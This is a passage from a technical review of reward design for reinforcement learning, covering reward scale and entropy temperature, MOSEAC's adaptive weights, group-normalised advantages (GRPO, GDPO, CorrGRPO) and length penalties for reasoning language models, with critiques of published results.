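Suppose the delivery robot makes a single choice between its three plans. With a weight of 1 on economy, Sprint scores 1.1, Steady 1.2 and Idle 1.0. The best probability of each plan is proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\alpha}$. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities are:

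| Rewards | Sprint | Steady | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| Unchanged | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| Multiplied by 10 | Under 0.01% | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

The robot chooses almost at random when rewards are small, and nearly always picks the plan that looks best when they are large. Large rewards are therefore a problem early in training, when the robot's estimates are often wrong. A product that shrinks to 0.001 weakens the task signal and also makes the robot's choices more random.

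MOSEAC's duration factor has a similar effect. In the driving simulation, it multiplies the task reward for a one-second action by 0.01 but doesn't shrink the randomness bonus. Relative to the task reward, the bonus therefore counts 100 times as much as it does for the shortest action.

Wang and Beltrame ran into the scale problem in their racing game, which divides the car's progress by 100 to calculate its reward. They report that SAC needs a very low temperature there, because otherwise the randomness bonus dominates. The algorithm adjusted the temperature automatically and made it extremely low towards the end of training. They attribute the narrow range of actions and slow improvement to this low temperature. The equivalence suggests a different explanation, because dividing both the rewards and the temperature by 100 leaves the best policy exactly as random as before, so a low temperature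 narrows the range of actions only if it is low relative to the rewards.

They suggest amplifying the reward at each step to speed up training, but warn that simply amplifying it could cause reward explosion. They expect an agent trained that way to become overoptimistic and settle into a local optimum.

### MOSEAC's changing weights

MOSEAC multiplies the duration-adjusted task reward by a weight $a_m$ and subtracts $a_e$ for each decision. The purpose of $a_m$ is to keep the reward from becoming too small to learn from or so large that it explodes. At regular intervals, the algorithm fits a straight line to the average rewards of recent episodes. If the line slopes downwards, the algorithm raises $a_m$ by a small step $\psi$, up to a cap, and recalculates $a_e$:

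$$a_m \leftarrow \min(a_m + \psi,\ a_{\max}), \qquad a_e = \frac{0.2}{1 + e^{a_m - 1}}.$$

In the driving simulation, $\psi$ is 0.0001, so raising $a_m$ from 1 to 2 takes 10,000 increases. Wang and Beltrame's first version had no cap, and they warned that a large $\psi$ could cause reward explosion. They added the cap in later versions.

The rule changes more than the strength of the signal:

| $a_m$ | $a_e$ | Ratio $a_m/a_e$ |
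|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 37 |
| 5 | 0.0036 | 1,390 |

The algorithm raises one weight and lowers the other, so the objective changes during training. Without discounting, an extra decision is worthwhile at the start if it adds more than 0.1 to the duration-adjusted task reward, but when $a_m$ reaches 5, it needs to add only 0.0007. Scaling up both weights by the same factor would strengthen the signal without changing the best policy.

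This matters less in the driving simulation than the ratios suggest. Reaching the goal during a very short action earns a reward of 500, and discounting already removes nearly 5 points for each extra decision before the goal. A penalty of 0.1 is small by comparison, so reducing it further makes little difference. The reduction matters more if rewards are small or the agent reaches the goal during a long action.

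A falling average reward is also a poor sign that the signal needs strengthening. Wang and Beltrame note that in tasks with random goals, the average fluctuates and can trigger repeated increases. If the average fluctuates around a steady level, the fitted line will slope downwards about half the time, even though the agent isn't getting worse. The rule never lowers $a_m$, so these unneeded increases accumulate.

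Wang and Beltrame compared training with and without the cap in their simulation of the wheeled Limo robot. Returns improved steadily with the cap, while returns without it followed a similar path at first but eventually diverged. Yet the uncapped agent generally used fewer decisions, and they report little harm to its task performance. Part of the divergence may come from how returns are measured, because $a_m$ is part of the reward and the same driving can earn a higher reward as $a_m$ rises.

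It is surprising that the robot made fewer decisions, since raising $a_m$ shrinks the penalty for each decision relative to the task reward. The larger rewards may have made the robot's actions less random, so it needed fewer corrections. This would happen if the temperature didn't rise as fast as $a_m$.

### The argument that MOSEAC converges

Wang and Beltrame argue that MOSEAC converges to a local optimum. They reason that the duration factor is positive, so it changes the size of the policy's updates but not their direction, and that $a_e$ is a small offset that doesn't change the direction either.

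Multiplying the reward by a positive factor leaves the best policy unchanged only if the factor is the same for every action. Here the factor varies with the action's duration, which the agent chooses. In the driving simulation, reaching the goal during the shortest action earns 100 times as much reward as reaching it during the longest.

The penalty for each decision can also change which policy is best, because policies differ in how many decisions they make. It is included to discourage unnecessary decisions, which it can do only by influencing the policy.

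A further argument is that, with fixed weights, each exact Bellman update brings a table of values closer to the correct one. While $a_m$ is rising, however, the correct values keep changing, so the argument applies only once $a_m$ has stopped at its cap, and only to exact tables. Neural networks don't have the same guarantee, and Bu and colleagues' critic networks diverged even though the weights in their rewards were fixed.

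Wang and Beltrame also offer a Lyapunov function, which is a standard tool for proving that a system settles down. It is a quantity that falls over time, like the energy of a ball rolling to rest at the bottom of a bowl. Theirs is

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}a_m^2 + \sum_s \big(Q - Q^*\big)^2,$$

where $Q$ is the current value estimate and $Q^*$ the ideal one. The first term rises whenever $a_m$ rises. Wang and Beltrame themselves conclude that $V$ increases until $a_m$ reaches the cap, which is the opposite of what the proof requires.

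They then state that $V$ stops changing at the cap and take this as a sign of stability. But the cap stops only the first term from changing. The second term measures the error in the value estimates, and if it stopped changing too, the estimates would no longer be getting closer to the ideal. A proof would have to show that this error falls, and theirs doesn't. The cap does guarantee that the weighted reward stays bounded if the task reward is bounded. In the driving simulation, for example, reaching the goal could never earn more than 500 times the cap.

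### Dividing by the spread within a group

Training for language models often does without a critic. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

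If the designer doubles every reward, the differences and the standard deviation both double, and the advantages stay the same. This protects training from rewards that are too large overall, but it can magnify differences that the designer meant to be negligible.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the designer subtracts $b$ for every token, which is a word or part of a word. If all the answers in a group are wrong, an answer of length $L_i$ has a reward of $-bL_i$, and its advantage is

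$$A_i = \frac{-bL_i + b\,\text{mean}(L)}{b\,\text{std}(L)} = -\frac{L_i - \text{mean}(L)}{\text{std}(L)}.$$

The weight $b$ cancels out of the advantages. For example, if four wrong answers have 980, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,020 tokens and $b = 0.00001$, their rewards differ by at most 0.0004, but their advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. In a group of four equally long answers with one correct, the correct answer's advantage is 1.5. Being 20 tokens shorter than average therefore produces almost as strong an update as being the only correct answer. Dividing $b$ by ten would change the advantages of the four wrong answers only through the tiny constant that programs add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

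*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) proves that the penalty cancels in a group of two wrong answers. The advantages in a group of two are always 0.71 and −0.71, or 1 and −1 under the other common definition of the standard deviation, so the paper is wrong to conclude that the advantage goes to infinity as the two lengths become more similar. The problem is that a one-token difference in length produces the same size of update as a 1,000-token difference. The paper's remedy is to penalise length only in correct answers, which gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero.

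*APR* (2026) points out that the same cancellation happens when all the answers are correct. It adds that DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, avoids the problem by training only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

Uniform groups can be common when questions are very easy or very hard for the model. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a group of eight answers is all correct or all wrong with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is under 1% for $p = 0.5$ but 43% for $p = 0.9$ or $p = 0.1$. Lowering $b$ to protect accuracy therefore weakens the penalty much more on questions of medium difficulty than on very easy or very hard ones.

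Advantages within a group also add up to zero, so some answers must score below average even if all of them are good. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that correct answers of above-average length may inevitably receive negative advantages, and that slight changes in a length penalty can noticeably change the direction of training. It therefore sets the penalty so that an answer with the highest task reward and average length doesn't get a negative advantage.

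Normalisation can magnify small differences in task reward as well as in length penalties. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains language models to recommend items and considers rewarding them by the share of people who named an item. If one list in a group contains an item named by one person in 40 and the other lists contain nothing that anyone named, the list with that single vote gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the item. One model trained with such fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another trained successfully once the researchers also controlled the length of its answers, and dividing by the spread within each group helped it. The paper therefore treats the fortyfold magnification as a worst case.

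Normalisation can also change where training settles. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a bonus for diverse answers that should make a model divide its responses between two options. With groups of four, the calculated share of the more common option is 0.875 without division by the standard deviation and 0.686 with it. A trained model with 9 billion parameters settled at 0.695, close to the figure with division. In the paper's tests on realistic tasks, though, dividing usually made much less difference.

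### Normalising each reward separately

The usual practice with several rewards is to add them and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide differences in how many objectives an answer meets. Suppose each of two answers can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. So when one answer meets neither objective, the other produces no stronger an update by meeting both than by meeting one.

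Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i} - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i} - \text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}.$$

With equal weights, totals of 0 and 1 still give 0.71 to the better answer, but totals of 0 and 2 now give it 1.41. GDPO then normalises the results across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

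GDPO produces more distinct advantages than GRPO, as Liu and colleagues emphasise, but this isn't always better, because it can separate answers with the same total, which are equally good by the designer's own weights. Suppose that, in a group of four, the first answer earns only reward 1, the second and third earn only reward 2, and the fourth earns nothing. GRPO gives the first three answers the same advantage. GDPO gives 0.63 to the first and 0.37 to the second and third, because reward 1 is rarer in this group. The effective weight on each reward is $w/\text{std}(r)$, so the rewards' relative weights vary from one question to the next.

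In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, GDPO gives no signal when the two rewards have equal weights, although they say it would give non-zero advantages. Two of three answers earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal either. GDPO gives non-zero advantages for each reward separately, but the two sets cancel exactly when added.

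Separate normalisation also changes what a penalty's weight does. If the designer writes the length penalty as $-bL$ and GDPO normalises it, $b$ cancels in every group, not just in uniform ones. A weight applied after normalisation still scales the update, so with a weight of 0.01 on length, a group of wrong answers gets only about 1% of a full-size update. Designers who use GDPO should therefore set priorities with weights applied after normalisation rather than with coefficients inside the rewards.

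Liu and colleagues tested the method by training small language models to call software tools. The model received 0 or 1 for using the required format, and between −3 and 3 for its choice of tools and settings. They trained each version five times, for 100 steps each, with four answers per question. The table gives the average results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
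|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO had the best results on both measures. With a 3-billion-parameter model, its lead over GRPO was smaller, at 40.9% to 39.2% for accuracy and 82.2% to 81.6% for format.

The third row shows that simply removing the division can cause another problem. Without it, totals of 0 and 1 give smaller advantages than totals of 0 and 2, but the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The different ranges of the two rewards suggest a more specific explanation. Suppose four answers are equally accurate and only one has the correct format. Its advantage is 0.75 without the division and 1.5 with it. If instead only one answer has the right tool call, scoring 3 while the others score −3, its advantage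 is 4.5 without the division and again 1.5 with it. So without the division, an update about format is a sixth as strong as one about accuracy. The division magnifies a negligible length penalty, but it may also have made the format reward strong enough to learn from.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, separately normalised continuous scores for the accuracy, completeness and writing quality of image captions. They report better results than with ordinary GRPO, so the benefit isn't limited to pass-or-fail rewards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that conflicting objectives can still interfere with each other under GDPO, because it combines them before updating the policy.

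### Normalising by correlation

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the total reward as the designer defined it and change only what GRPO divides by. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so a reward with a large range can dominate it. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total variance, even though the other two are the ones that are strongly related. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale:

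$$A_i = \frac{\sum_l \big(r_{l,i} - \text{mean}(r_l)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ within the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Each reward that varies contributes 1, its correlation with itself, and a reward that is the same for every answer contributes nothing.

This restores the penalty's weight when every answer in a group is wrong. Only length varies in such a group, so the denominator is about 1 and the advantage is about $-b$ times the difference from the average length. With $b = 0.00001$, an answer 20 tokens shorter than average gets an advantage of 0.0002 instead of 1.22.

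CorrGRPO doesn't solve the problem that motivated GDPO. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 2 all give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5. When both rewards vary together, the numerator and denominator both double. As Hu and colleagues show, CorrGRPO multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number. This changes how much each question counts in training but doesn't change which of its answers the model should prefer.

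The formula can also produce very large advantages when rewards conflict. Suppose one answer scores 1 and 0 on two rewards, and the other scores 0 and 0.5. The totals are 1 and 0.5, but the correlation between the rewards is −1, so the sum of correlations is zero and only $\epsilon$ remains in the denominator. If $\epsilon$ is a millionth, the better answer's advantage is 250,000. Larger groups make a correlation of exactly −1 less likely, but capping the advantages would still be wise.

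Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on code generation with seven rewards, whose weights ranged from 0.05 for valid syntax to 0.60 for passing every test. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of 228 held-out programming problems, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average over four sets of problems at all four model sizes. In a second experiment, agents had to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Replacing GRPO with CorrGRPO raised a combined score for usefulness and security from 60.1% to 89.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 80.3% to 79.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

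Part of CorrGRPO's improvement over GRPO may come from the size of its updates. Suppose half the answers in a coding group get full marks on all seven rewards and the other half get zero. The total ranges from 0 to 1.5, and all seven rewards are perfectly correlated, so the denominator is 7. The advantages are about 0.11 and −0.11, compared with about 1 and −1 under GRPO. Smaller advantages can keep the model closer to the original, particularly if the algorithm includes a fixed-strength penalty for moving away from it. Hu and colleagues observed that models trained with CorrGRPO tended to keep more randomness in their answers, which fits this explanation. Comparing CorrGRPO with GRPO at several update strengths would show how much of the gain comes from the correlations themselves.

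## Correct answers and short answers in language models

Language models that solve maths or programming problems usually write out their reasoning before answering. Training them for correctness alone can make this reasoning very long, and every token takes time and computation. Designers therefore often reward brevity as well as correctness, and how they combine the two rewards affects how much reasoning the model does on difficult questions.

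Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $\ell$ be the answer's length in tokens, and let $L$ be the maximum length. A sum subtracts a length penalty from every answer:

$$r = c - \lambda\,\frac{\ell}{L}.$$

A gated reward pays a bonus for brevity only if the answer is correct:

$$r = c\,\Big(1 + \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\Big)\Big).$$

The weights $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set how much length matters. Under the gated reward, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, and a correct one earns between 1 and $1+\alpha$, depending on its length. A long correct answer therefore still earns a reward, just as the delivery robot with reward $x \times V(y)$ earned something for a wasteful delivery but nothing for staying at its dock.

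### When long reasoning beats a quick guess

Suppose a model can reason for $\ell$ tokens and succeed with probability $p$, or guess using almost no tokens and succeed with probability $q$. Under the sum, reasoning has the higher expected reward when

$$p - \lambda\,\frac{\ell}{L} > q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p - q > \lambda\,\frac{\ell}{L}.$$

Under the gated reward, it does when

$$p\,\Big(1 + \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\Big)\Big) > q\,(1 + \alpha), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p}{q} > \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\alpha(1-\ell/L)}.$$

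Whether reasoning raises the expected reward depends on the difference between the two probabilities under the sum, and on their ratio under the gated reward. If both weights are 0.3 and reasoning takes the maximum length, reasoning has the higher expected reward under the sum only if it adds more than 0.3 to the chance of success, and under the gated reward only if it multiplies that chance by more than 1.3.

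| Question | Chance of success (reason / guess) | Sum (reason / guess) | Gated reward (reason / guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.20 / 0.02 | −0.10 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.026 |
| Medium | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Easy | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 1.04 |

The best policy under the summed reward gives up on the hard question, even though reasoning makes success ten times as likely, while the best policy under the gated reward attempts it. Under both rewards, the best policy guesses on the easy question, which lowers accuracy on it from 95% to 80%.

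The gate therefore preserves the incentive to reason much better on hard questions than on easy ones. Reasoning is worthwhile on the hard question for any $\alpha$ below 9, but on the easy one only for $\alpha$ below about 0.19. With the sum, $\lambda$ must be below 0.18 for the hard question and 0.15 for the easy one. If reasoning raised the chance of success only from 0.01 to 0.05, $\lambda$ would have to be below 0.04.

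The sum is still the right rule for some purposes. If a company pays for every token and each correct answer is worth a fixed amount, the sum can represent its profit, and giving up on an expensive question may be sensible. The gated reward doesn't count tokens spent on wrong answers. A model that can't solve a question earns 0 whether it stops after ten tokens or 8,000, so the reward gives no incentive to stop early.

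A designer can also apply an additive length penalty only above a threshold. *Read Before You Use* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, adds a length penalty to a correctness score from 0 to 1. The penalty is zero up to twice the length of the reference answer, then rises steadily to 0.5 at four times that length. The penalty therefore gives the model no reason to cut an explanation that fits within twice the reference length. Above that threshold, brevity can still make up for lost correctness, because a fully correct answer at four times the reference length earns the same 0.5 as a short answer that is half right.

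### One model trained on several rewards

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* compares these formulas under identical training conditions. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 15,000 maths problems, with reasoning limited to 8,192 tokens. They used GRPO with groups of 16 answers and trained for up to 1,200 steps. The sum and the basic gated reward both used a weight of 0.3, as in the example above.

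The table gives results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the sum $c - 0.3\,\ell/L$ calculated from each model's average accuracy and length, counting all tokens as reasoning.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Average tokens | Score under the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.8% | 5,553 | 0.68 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 | 0.74 |
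| Sum, after 400 steps | 86.8% | 3,279 | 0.75 |
| Sum, after 1,200 steps | 68.0% | 561 | 0.66 |
| Gated, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 | 0.76 |
| Gated, another run | 59.6% | 591 | 0.57 |
| Gated and adaptive | 88.4% | 2,134 | 0.81 |

The model trained on the sum ended up with very short answers and much lower accuracy. The last column suggests that this behaviour did not maximise the sum. The final model scores lower under the sum than the original model did, and lower than it did after 400 steps. The model trained on the adaptive gated reward scores highest of all. So on these questions the collapse was mainly a failure of training rather than the result of a badly chosen reward, and stopping after 400 steps would have avoided it.

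On harder questions, the sum itself explains more of the loss in accuracy. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 difficult competition problems, the model trained on the sum got nothing right and used 1,810 tokens per question, while the original model got 30% right and used 13,298. Under the sum, the short wrong answers score −0.07, higher than the −0.19 for the original model's long attempts. The adaptive model scored higher still, at 0.04, because it solved 36.7% of the problems using 8,922 tokens per question.

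ACOER, the adaptive version, changes the gated reward in two ways. It measures length against a budget of 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, instead of a fixed maximum. Its weight also starts at 0.02, rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% when accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more. The printed formula takes the logarithm of a number that reaches zero when an answer is 1.2 times the budget, so anyone implementing it would need to cap the length.

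ACOER shortened answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems by 79% without losing accuracy. On the hardest level, it shortened them by 53% and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results come from a single training run. One stable run is weak evidence that ACOER's adjustments prevent collapse, because one of the two runs with the basic gated reward also stayed stable. The researchers acknowledge that they used few random seeds and only one model size.

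### Whether penalties on wrong answers caused the collapse

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* attributes most of the collapses to length penalties on wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO can turn a tiny difference in length into a full-size update. At 20% accuracy, only 2.8% of groups of 16 would be entirely wrong. The paper adds that groups with both right and wrong answers also push the wrong ones to be shorter, though less strongly.

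To test this explanation, the researchers kept the gated bonus for correct answers and added a length term for wrong ones, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. All three runs collapsed, to accuracies between 61.8% and 66.2%. But the printed reward for a wrong answer in these runs is

$$-\beta\,\Big(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\Big),$$

which is $-\beta$ for an answer with no reasoning and 0 for one of maximum length. This penalises short wrong answers, while the paper's theory assumes a penalty of $-\beta\ell$, which penalises long ones. The same formula appears in the definition of the rewards and in the appendix that lists them exactly.

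The sign may be a printing error. But if the researchers trained on the printed formula, the three runs collapsed despite an incentive to make wrong answers longer, and the theory can't explain that. The bonus for short correct answers could have caused the collapses, as it must have in the gated run that collapsed with no penalty on wrong answers. If each run had an even chance of collapsing for that reason, all three would collapse one time in eight.

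The paper also reports that all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, but only one of the six others did. Three of the collapsed methods came from earlier research, and only one of these, the plain sum, has a printed formula that fits the theory. Of the other two, GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1 at any length, and ReCut penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. The experiments show that training with length rewards can easily collapse, but they don't establish that penalising long wrong answers is the main cause.

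### Lowering the weight or adding a gate

If a length reward makes a model too brief, the obvious remedy is to lower the reward's weight. Liu and colleagues compared this with adding a gate, which gives the length reward only to correct answers. Their maths experiment used GDPO, their method that normalises each reward separately, to train a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Without the gate, every answer within the limit earned the length reward, whether or not it was correct. The results below are for AIME 2024.

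| Weight on length | Ungated: accuracy | Ungated: over the limit | Gated: accuracy | Gated: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Before training, the model scored 55.4% and went over the limit 85.6% of the time. Reducing the ungated weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed its behaviour. Adding the gate at a weight of 1 raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and let the model write many more long answers.

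Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. When they trained a smaller model, it reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score dropped. A break-even calculation suggests a further reason. Let $p$ be the chance of success with a long answer and $q$ the chance with one inside the limit. With a weight of $w$ on length, going over the limit is worthwhile when

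$$p - q > w \quad \text{(ungated)}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > (1+w)\,q \quad \text{(gated)}.$$

Without the gate, going over the limit can never be worthwhile at a weight of 1, because a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. At a weight of 0.5, a long answer is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, which is probably rare for this model. With the gate and a weight of 1, a long answer only has to more than double the chance of success, so a rise from 10% to 25% is enough.

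The calculation is only approximate for GDPO, because separate normalisation changes the effective weights from question to question. But ordinary GRPO behaved similarly. Without the gate, 2.1% of its answers exceeded the limit at a weight of 1, 2.3% at 0.5 and 4.9% at 0.25.

Liu and colleagues report that adjusting the weight had a more predictable effect once the gate was in place. This was clearest with GRPO, where the share of over-length answers rose from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2% as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25. With GDPO, almost all the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and accuracy didn't improve.

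The gated model did better than the original on both measures. It is less clear whether the gate gives a better compromise than a suitable ungated weight, because the ungated GDPO models all went over the limit on 3.9% of AIME answers or fewer. An ungated weight of 0.1, for example, might have produced similar accuracy and length. AIME 2024 also has only 30 questions, so a difference of one or two percentage points may be noise.

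### Correct answers that score below average

A correct answer can still get a negative advantage under a gated reward. Suppose correct answers earn $1 - 0.3\,\ell/L$ and wrong ones earn 0, which is the same kind of gated reward written as a penalty. In a group of eight, six correct answers use 10% of the maximum length and earn 0.97 each. A seventh is correct but uses the full length, so it earns 0.70, and the eighth is wrong. The average is 0.815, so the long correct answer has a negative advantage and the model becomes less likely to write it.

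*SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that negative advantages like this suppress exploratory reasoning that hard questions need. In this example, though, the update does what the designer wanted, because the model usually gets the question right with far fewer tokens. With a weight of 0.3, a correct answer always earns at least 0.70, so its reward can fall below the group average only if more than 70% of the group's answers are correct. The danger to hard questions is therefore indirect, because a model that learns to avoid long reasoning on easy questions may also avoid it on hard ones. A larger weight or an unbounded penalty could directly harm performance on hard questions.

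The remedy in *SmartThinker* is to calculate the largest weight that keeps every correct answer at or above the group average. If $s_i$ is the length score, which is zero or negative for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, the condition is

$$\lambda \le \frac{\text{share of wrong answers}}{\text{mean}(s) - \min(s)}.$$

In the group of eight, the limit is $0.125/0.8$, or about 0.16. Hu and colleagues set the weight exactly at the limit, so the longest penalised answer scores the average and has an advantage of zero. The model therefore learns nothing from that answer, even if it is one of only two correct answers to a hard question. When every answer is correct, the share of wrong answers is zero, and so is the weight. Taken literally, the formula removes the incentive for brevity on questions the model always gets right, where shortening should be safest.

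Their method also penalises only the part of a correct answer beyond an estimated best length. The estimate treats the lengths of all answers and of correct answers as two bell curves, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. If correct answers vary less in length, accuracy peaks at

$$\ell^* = \mu_2 - (\mu_1 - \mu_2)\,\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}.$$

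For example, if all answers average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and correct ones average 4,500 with a standard deviation of 1,500, the estimated best length is 3,857 tokens. An estimate from one group of answers will be noisy, and Hu and colleagues call the bell-curve assumption highly idealised. They still report shortening answers by up to 52.6% while improving accuracy.

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, change the advantages directly. If a correct answer has a zero or negative advantage, they raise it to the smallest positive advantage in the group. They also cap the advantages of wrong answers at zero. The cap matters because a wrong answer gets a reward of 0, but an answer that exceeds the maximum length gets −1. If three answers are wrong and a fourth is too long, the average reward is −0.25.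 Without the cap, the three wrong answers would have positive advantages, and the model would become more likely to repeat them.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, object that wrong answers distort the comparison between correct ones. If correct answers earn $1 - \gamma\ell$ and wrong ones 0, a share $\rho$ of the group is correct, and correct answers have an average length of $\bar\ell$, then a correct answer exceeds the group average by

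$$(1-\rho)(1-\gamma\bar\ell) - \gamma(\ell - \bar\ell).$$

The last term compares the answer's length with the average for correct answers only, so wrong answers don't distort that comparison. But the length penalty lowers the first term, the credit every correct answer gets for being correct. This reduction is greatest when correct answers are long and rare, as they often are on hard questions.

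Peng and colleagues calculate a separate length advantage among correct answers and multiply it by the share of correct answers, so that brevity matters less on harder questions. In *SmartThinker*, by contrast, the weight tends to rise with the share of wrong answers. Removing the multiplication lowered the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' model on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9%. Keeping it but comparing lengths across the whole group lowered accuracy only to 25.4%, but made answers on MATH-500 22% longer. Scaling by difficulty therefore seems to provide most of the protection on hard questions, although the 4.6-point difference on AIME amounts to less than two questions.

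### Lost accuracy on easy questions

The break-even calculation predicts that a gated length penalty can hurt performance on easy questions more than on hard ones. Results from Peng and colleagues fit this prediction. One of their comparison models used a linear length penalty, and their formula for such penalties applies them only to correct answers. The table shows accuracy and average token counts for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

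| Test, from easiest to hardest | Correctness only | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 76.1%, 421 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 86.1%, 4,166 tokens | 84.3%, 3,069 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0%, 11,202 tokens | 23.3%, 10,160 tokens |

The penalty reduced accuracy by 9 percentage points on the easiest test and by less than 2 on the others. A second model lost 10 points on GSM8K, where its answers shrank to 224 tokens. Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is too weak on easy problems and too strong on hard ones, but on GSM8K it was strong enough to remove useful reasoning. They trained only on competition problems, so the models may have learned to be brief on those and carried this over to easier questions they hadn't trained on. The training algorithms also differ slightly between the two columns.

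Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with a penalty on the whole answer. With this penalty, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 79.5% on MATH-500 but rose from 26.7% to 29.8% on AIME 2024. Their own method divides the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and measures how much each step raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. If a correct answer is longer than the group's median correct answer, the method applies most of the penalty to the steps that helped least.

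This method scored 86.5% on MATH-500 with 1,597 tokens, about the same length as with the whole-answer penalty. It also rewards helpful steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect. A more controlled comparison used the same penalty spread evenly over the steps. Average accuracy over five tests was 53.4% either way, but answers averaged 4,676 tokens with the even penalty and 3,486 when the penalty targeted the less useful steps.

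### Penalising length without rewarding short mistakes

Some rewards penalise long wrong answers without paying for short ones. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, compare each answer's length with the group average and convert the difference into a score $b$ between −1 and 1, which is positive for shorter answers. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.3\,b & \text{if correct,} \\ 0.1 + 0.3\,\min(0, b) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

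A wrong answer of average length or shorter earns 0.1, and a longer one earns less. If the model always reasons at length on the hard question from the earlier example, its answers are close to the group's average length, so $b$ is about 0. Its expected reward is then 0.28, compared with at most 0.124 for an occasional quick guess. On the easy question, a guess could earn up to 1.06, more than the 0.955 for reasoning, so this reward can also favour guessing there.

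In their experiments, the model scored higher when the length reward was introduced later. The full method first trains the model on correctness plus a bonus for resolving uncertainty as it reasons, then introduces the length reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 68.4% over five tests, compared with 62.9% at almost the same length when trained with only the length phase, and 62.6% when trained with both rewards from the start. The 68.4% is the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1%, so the benefit of waiting may be smaller than the main comparison suggests.

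Jiang and colleagues' full method shortened answers and improved average accuracy on all four models they trained, even though its second phase penalises long wrong answers. This suggests that such penalties don't inevitably cause collapse under GRPO, but it isn't a direct test, because the first phase, training data and length limits all differ from those in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*.

### A published reward for mathematical proofs

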